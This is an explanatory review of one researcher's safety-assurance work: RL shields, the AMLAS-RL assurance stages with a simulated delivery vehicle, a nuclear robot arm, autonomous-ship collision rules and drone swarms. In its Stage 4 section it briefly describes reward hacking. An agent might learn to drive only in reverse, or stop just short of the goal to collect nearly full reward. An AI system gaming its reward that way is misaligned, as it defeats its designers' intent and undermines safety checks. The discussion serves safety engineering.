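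Some earlier shields avoided this problem by comparing each action with the safest one available. However, if every action is dangerous, such a shield still allows the least dangerous. With an absolute limit, Scarbro and colleagues could prove a bound for the whole journey. Over m steps, the probability of reaching an unsafe position is at most

1 − (1 − λ)ᵐ

This bound requires perfect perception, a safe starting position and a journey on which the shield always leaves at least one action. It also grows quickly, reaching 39% after 50 steps with λ = 0.01 and 5% with λ = 0.001.

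The guarantee is narrower when perception is imperfect. Conformal prediction ensures that the set contains the true position 95% of the time on average, provided that new images resemble those used for the adjustment. In glare or rain, the set could contain the true position much less often. The team's stated aim is to guarantee that each allowed action also meets the risk limit with 95% probability. This is difficult partly because the shield affects where the aeroplane goes, and therefore which images the camera records. Even this guarantee would assume perfect perception after the current step. In the case study, the shield reduced the probability of reaching unsafe positions compared with shields designed for perfect perception.

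### Other work on uncertainty and verification

DeepDECS uses fixed probabilities, but engineers often have little data on how frequently a robot's parts fail. *Bayesian Learning for the Robust Verification of Autonomous Robots* (2024), which Imrie co-wrote, combines existing knowledge with observations to estimate a range for each failure rate, including those of catastrophic events that have not happened yet. The team used these ranges to calculate best and worst cases for an underwater robot that inspects and repairs infrastructure.

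Parley, also from 2024, addresses when a system should collect more information. More frequent measurements reduce a robot's uncertainty about its position, for instance, but take time or energy. Parley and its extension, Parley+, use probabilistic model checking to find controllers that balance the benefit of more information against the resources needed to collect it.

Imrie was first author of the 2024 paper on Aloft, a simulated mine in which researchers can test drone controllers. The team built the simulation from a 3D scan of a mock-up of a mine. In their example, a drone loses communication during an inspection and has to return by itself without hitting anyone.

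Imrie also worked on a 2024 case study of adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a safe distance from the one in front. The study verified the controllers' code, including versions that used neural networks, and each verification took minutes. Most of his York papers instead verify a model of the controller, so a programming mistake could still make the real system unsafe.

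## Reinforcement learning, ships and emergent behaviour, 2024 to 2026

Unlike DeepDECS, reinforcement learning (RL) does not need engineers to build a model, but its agents make dangerous mistakes while they learn. A shield can block these mistakes only if it can identify dangerous actions, and most shields rely on hand-written rules or prior knowledge of the environment to do so.

### A shield that learns from failures

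Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments via Adaptive Shielding*, presented ADVICE, a shield that starts with no such knowledge. Imrie was the last of the four authors, and the European Conference on Artificial Intelligence accepted the paper in 2025. ADVICE works as follows:

1. The agent first trains for 1,000 episodes without a shield. ADVICE labels an action unsafe if it immediately ended the episode in a failure, such as a collision. It labels an action safe if it completed some or all of the task, or if it was the first of the episode. It leaves the rest unlabelled.
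2. A neural network learns to represent each action, together with the situation in which the agent took it, as a point in an abstract space. Training pulls points with the same label together and pushes safe and unsafe points apart.
3. When the agent chooses a new action, ADVICE finds the five nearest labelled points and allows the action if at least four are safe. Otherwise it tests a range of alternatives and, from those that pass, picks the one with the highest expected reward.

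ADVICE adjusts the threshold of four according to the agent's record. It compares the failure rate over the last three episodes with the rate over the last 25. If five of the last 25 ended in failure, for example, two failures in the last three are enough to raise the threshold to five. If the agent has been unusually safe, the threshold can fall to three.

In tests with a simulated car, ADVICE cut safety violations by about 50% compared with leading alternatives. In one task, six obstacles formed a wall with room to squeeze through. An unshielded agent learned to drive through the wall, while the agent with ADVICE went round it. Detours like this lowered the agent's reward, but in a similar task the difference in reward almost disappeared when the team doubled the time limit.

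The main drawback of ADVICE is that the agent has to crash during the first 1,000 episodes for the shield to learn anything, which is acceptable in a simulator but not on a real robot. Engineers might be able to train the shield in simulation first, since a shield trained on one task also cut violations by more than half on a similar one, but both tasks were simulated. If ADVICE finds no safe alternative, it lets the original action go ahead, whereas the shield that Imrie and colleagues designed for taxiing aeroplanes would block every action.

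### How AMLAS-RL adapts AMLAS

Even with a shield, engineers have to show that the finished system is safe enough. York's AMLAS method helps them do this for components that learn from labelled examples, and companies have adopted it. In April 2026, for example, Rajiv Murali of Thales was due to speak on aligning the assurance of naval camera systems with AMLAS, according to UDT's *Evaluation of an assurance framework for naval electro-optic-based machine learning applications* (2026). An RL agent, however, generates its own data by acting rather than learning from a fixed set of labelled examples, and each action affects what it encounters next.

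*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* sets out AMLAS-RL, which keeps the six stages of AMLAS. Engineers write part of the safety argument at each stage, and return to an earlier stage if they find that a requirement is not met. Imrie and his co-authors illustrate the process with a simulated two-wheeled delivery vehicle. It has to reach a goal while avoiding an obstacle and eight unsafe zones that could damage its cargo, all placed at random.

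**Stage 1, safety scoping,** is the same as in AMLAS. Engineers decide what the component must achieve for the whole system to be safe. The vehicle has three requirements:

- It must reach the goal before its energy runs out in at least 60% of missions. It starts with 250 units and uses one per timestep.
- It must spend no more than 20 timesteps in unsafe zones, because longer exposure could damage the goods.
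- It must collide with the obstacle in at most 10% of missions, partly because retrieving a damaged vehicle puts workers at risk.

**Stage 2, safety requirements,** turns these into requirements for the learned component. For a pedestrian detector, engineers might set a maximum rate of missed pedestrians. Such a limit is harder to set for an RL agent's individual actions, since a left turn may be harmless or may lead to a crash ten steps later. AMLAS-RL therefore assesses whole sequences of actions, and the component's requirements overlap with those of the system. In the example, the two sets are identical because the agent has full control of the vehicle. The engineers also note that avoiding collisions and unsafe zones can conflict with reaching the goal.

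**Stage 3, data management,** changes the most. AMLAS requires training data to be accurate, complete, relevant and balanced. When an agent learns in a simulator, AMLAS-RL applies the same four criteria to the simulator and the training:

- **Accuracy:** the simulator reproduces real-world dynamics.
- **Completeness:** it covers the environment in which the system will operate.
- **Relevance:** simulated sensor readings match those the real system will receive.
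- **Balance:** training makes the agent explore widely and return to situations where necessary.

This stage produces a training plan, an internal test plan and a verification plan instead of datasets. A separate team writes the verification plan and keeps it from the developers so they cannot tune the agent to pass it. The vehicle's developers planned 500 training episodes and 1,000 test trials. The verification team planned 500 trials with random starts and 250 with the vehicle starting 0.2 to 0.3 metres from the obstacle. It also planned to build a Markov chain from 5,000 further trials and analyse it with the model checker PRISM.

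**Stage 4, model learning,** includes designing the reward. At each step, the vehicle earns a reward proportional to how much closer it gets to the goal. The developers intended to deduct 0.1 for each step in an unsafe zone and 10 for a collision. The published formula subtracts penalties that are already negative, which would reward the vehicle for crashing. This is probably a misprint, since the trained vehicle usually avoided the obstacle.

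Even a correct formula can lead to reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward by behaving in a way its designers did not want. Imrie and his co-authors give the example of a vehicle that learns to always drive in reverse, which could be dangerous depending on how it carries the goods. The published formula also gives no bonus for arriving. Over a mission, the rewards for getting closer add up to the vehicle's overall progress, so a vehicle that stopped just short of the goal would earn almost the full reward and still fail.

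**Stage 5, model verification,** tests behaviour directly for such failures instead of relying on the reward. The table shows the results of the developers' own tests and of the verification.

| | Requirement | Internal tests | Random starts | Starts near obstacle | Model checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trials | | 1,000 | 500 | 250 | 5,000 |
| Reached the goal | At least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% | 60.4% |
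| Average timesteps in unsafe zones | At most 20 in a mission | 15.94 | 15.51 | 23.48 | 17.52 |
| Collided | At most 10% | 7.56% | 5.4% | 7.6% | 5.8% |

The vehicle appeared to meet every requirement until the verification team started it near the obstacle, where it failed to meet two of them. Imrie and his co-authors therefore advise returning to Stage 3 to revise the plans.

**Stage 6, model deployment,** tests the component as part of the complete system. AMLAS already requires a log of erroneous outputs, and AMLAS-RL extends the log to include the sequences of states that led to a failure. If the team used the log to trace failures to a particular action, it might add a shield to override that action. The example vehicle did not reach this stage.

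### How much the vehicle results show

The 60.2% success rate is too close to the limit to show that the vehicle meets its first requirement. With 1,000 trials, the standard error is

√(0.602 × 0.398 / 1000) ≈ 0.015

or about 1.5 percentage points. A vehicle with a true success rate of 59% would do at least this well in almost one set of tests in four. The 5,000 trials used for model checking reduce the standard error to 0.7 points, but 60.4% is still less than one standard error above the limit. If that is the true rate, it would take about 40,000 trials to be reasonably sure that the vehicle passes.

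The failure near the obstacle is uncertain for the same reason. With only 250 trials, the standard error on 57.6% is 3.1 points, so the true rate could easily be above 60%. Returning to an earlier stage is still a sensible precaution. The vehicle also spent about 50% longer in unsafe zones on average from these starts, although the published results omit the spread needed to judge that difference.

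The collision results are stronger. With random starts, the collision rate of 5.4% has a standard error of 1 point, so it is well below the 10% limit. However, 1,000 trials cannot produce the internal figure of exactly 7.56%.

The team compared the average number of timesteps in unsafe zones with a limit of 20 that applies to every mission. If nine missions in ten involved 10 timesteps in unsafe zones and the tenth involved 70, the average would be 16, but one mission in ten would break the limit. The model checking has the same weakness because it also calculated an average. The team could have added a count of timesteps in unsafe zones to the Markov chain and used PRISM to calculate how often the count exceeds 20.

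The paper's model-checking formulas also mistakenly swap the codes for a collision (2) and reaching the goal (3). As printed, the formulas require the vehicle to crash in at least 60% of missions and reach the goal in at most 10%. The reported results match the intended formulas.

About 32% of the internal trials ended because the vehicle ran out of energy. Successful missions took an average of only 89 of the 250 available timesteps, so many of the vehicles that ran out had probably got stuck or wandered off. The requirement allows this, but a delivery company might want to know why it happens.

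### The planned study with a physical robot

Imrie and his co-authors treat the vehicle as a first demonstration. They say that Stages 3 and 4 may overlap, because the reward designed in Stage 4 affects which situations the agent explores, and therefore the data criteria set in Stage 3. They also assume that the simulator captures the vehicle and its surroundings perfectly, an assumption that is easy to meet when the vehicle exists only in simulation. They plan to repeat the task with a physical robot, such as the wheeled Husky, after training it in simulation. No such study appears to have been published.

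However, the team has worked with a physical robot arm. In a project that began in 2024, Hawkins, Imrie, Stefanakos and Shahbeigi studied how to assure an RL-controlled arm for cleaning up contaminated gloveboxes, the sealed compartments in which nuclear workers handle radioactive material. In *Assuring AI in nuclear decommissioning*, Imrie and Stefanakos (2025) describe the set-up: an industrial arm, two 3D cameras, 3D-printed "fuel pellets" and a makeshift glass wall that could confuse the cameras. They trained the arm in a simulated copy of the set-up.

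The team worked through the ways the arm could fail and derived requirements such as sorting objects correctly and keeping the glovebox intact. They assumed that objects would not be tangled and that nobody would correct the arm. They then applied AMLAS to the arm's training and deployment, which also required them to justify their choice of simulator. In June 2025 Imrie and Stefanakos promised a fuller application of AMLAS within months, but they do not appear to have published it or any measured results for the arm.

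When Imrie presented the project to nuclear specialists that month, someone asked about deliberately testing systems until they fail. He said he finds such tests invaluable because they help engineers show that they understand a system's behaviour. He added that too little testing could cost more in the long run.

### Autonomous ships and the rules for avoiding collisions

Imrie has also been looking at autonomous ships. In his July 2026 interview with the Centre for Assuring Autonomy, he discussed the COLREGs, the international regulations for preventing collisions at sea. Engineers can program an autonomous ship to follow the rules for specific encounters, such as overtaking and crossing. But if another vessel ignores the rules, a ship must still do what it can to avoid a collision, even if this means departing from the usual rule. Imrie thinks engineers cannot yet encode this flexibility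 in a way they can test with confidence. He opposes rewriting the COLREGs to suit AI because he thinks it would make seafarers' work much harder.

Timing is part of the difficulty. Suppose two ships are 2 nautical miles apart and closing at 20 knots, so they would meet in six minutes. One should give way but has not turned. If the other departs from the usual rule too early, the two may turn into each other's path, but if it waits too long, it may run out of room. Engineers can simulate many such encounters, which suggests that the problem is at least partly testable. DNV has presented its work on simulating collision avoidance to York researchers, according to DNV's *Strengthening Research Collaboration Through Reciprocal Visits*. However, DNV does not specify whether its simulations include ships that break the rules, and a simulation can include only the kinds of rule-breaking its designers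 think of.

Imrie is also concerned that crews may behave differently around an autonomous ship because they do not trust it. The autonomous ship would then respond to their new behaviour, and shipping as a whole could change in ways nobody considered when assessing its safety. He says there is little or no real-world data on this.

Preston (2026) offers some related support for this concern, warning in *Mapping safe maritime pilotage* that directing ships remotely would change how the people involved work together and could sometimes increase risk. Preston is Imrie's colleague at York, but the study is a collaboration with the International Maritime Pilots' Association, whose secretary general also wants to know how sensitive pilotage is to new technology. Neither researcher has measured how crews react to autonomous ships. Better data may come from an international code for autonomous ships,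 which will be voluntary from 2026 to 2030. Another researcher interviewed by the University of York says European policymakers are considering how to use that period to collect real-world evidence.

### Emergent behaviour and the SALSA simulator

Imrie sees a similar problem in the emergent behaviour of robot swarms. He told the Centre for Assuring Autonomy that predicting such behaviour is extremely difficult, if not impossible. He thinks this is also true within a single robot, where the vision system and the controller can interact in unexpected ways. But researchers can measure, to some degree, how much emergence a system shows. Imrie is interested in monitoring these measures in working systems so that engineers can investigate unusual values.

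His doctoral work provides evidence on both sides. He did not plan for his foraging agents to shuttle, but he proved that his midpoint rule leads to even spacing on a loop, so some collective behaviour is predictable when the rules are simple enough. In research outside York, Talamali, Saha and Marshall found that a swarm can adapt better with a shorter communication range, which is counterintuitive but does not show that group behaviour is unpredictable.

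Monitoring would also have to distinguish harmful emergence from useful emergence, since a swarm depends on emergence to work. Engineers would need to establish a normal range during testing and decide how far outside it a value must be to justify an investigation. Imrie has not yet proposed a particular measure or threshold.

Simulation is another way to discover unexpected behaviour. *SALSA* (Beedle, Imrie and Calinescu, 2024) presents a drone-swarm simulator that came out of research on forest health. Users can change settings such as the number of drones or their sensor range during a run and watch the effect, or queue many tests to run automatically. The drones are circles moving in two dimensions, which keeps the simulator fast. Once an algorithm works, users are meant to move it to a more realistic simulator.

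To demonstrate SALSA, Beedle and colleagues had simulated swarms of 10 to 50 drones search for 50,000 trees. They compared five algorithms in a total of 125 runs of 20 minutes each. The best was pheromone avoidance, in which drones leave virtual trails and keep away from areas that others have visited. It found nearly all the trees with 30 drones, and its results varied least. But SALSA's drones read the trails from a shared list, which real drones could maintain only by communicating reliably. The simulator also counted a tree as found as soon as a drone's sensor covered it, so the tests did not show whether drones could recognise a diseased tree.

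Beedle and colleagues also measured SALSA's speed on a laptop. They define their speed ratio as simulated time divided by real time, but the figures make sense only as real time divided by simulated time. Read that way, 100 simulated seconds took about 0.2 seconds with 10 drones and 100 targets, and 94 seconds with 1,000 drones and 10,000 targets. They conclude that SALSA handles large swarms better than an older simulator, SwarmLab. However, they used SwarmLab's published figures instead of running both simulators on the same computer, and SwarmLab simulates three dimensions.

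### The energy partnership with DNV

The partnership with DNV is Imrie's newest project. Innovate UK's *Safety Assurance of AI-based Energy Sector Applications (KTP Associate)* describes a two-year associate post with DNV's Digital Energy team in Glasgow, with access to the company's Spadeadam test site. According to the University of York, companies that want to use AI in safety-critical energy systems lack safety cases that regulators would trust, particularly for AI that can behave differently given the same input. The associate will review the AI in use across the sector and try the adapted methods on a real energy system.

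Applications closed on 18 June 2026. In July, Imrie said that recruitment was under way and that the partners hoped to start later in the year. They do not appear to have announced an appointment or a start date since then.
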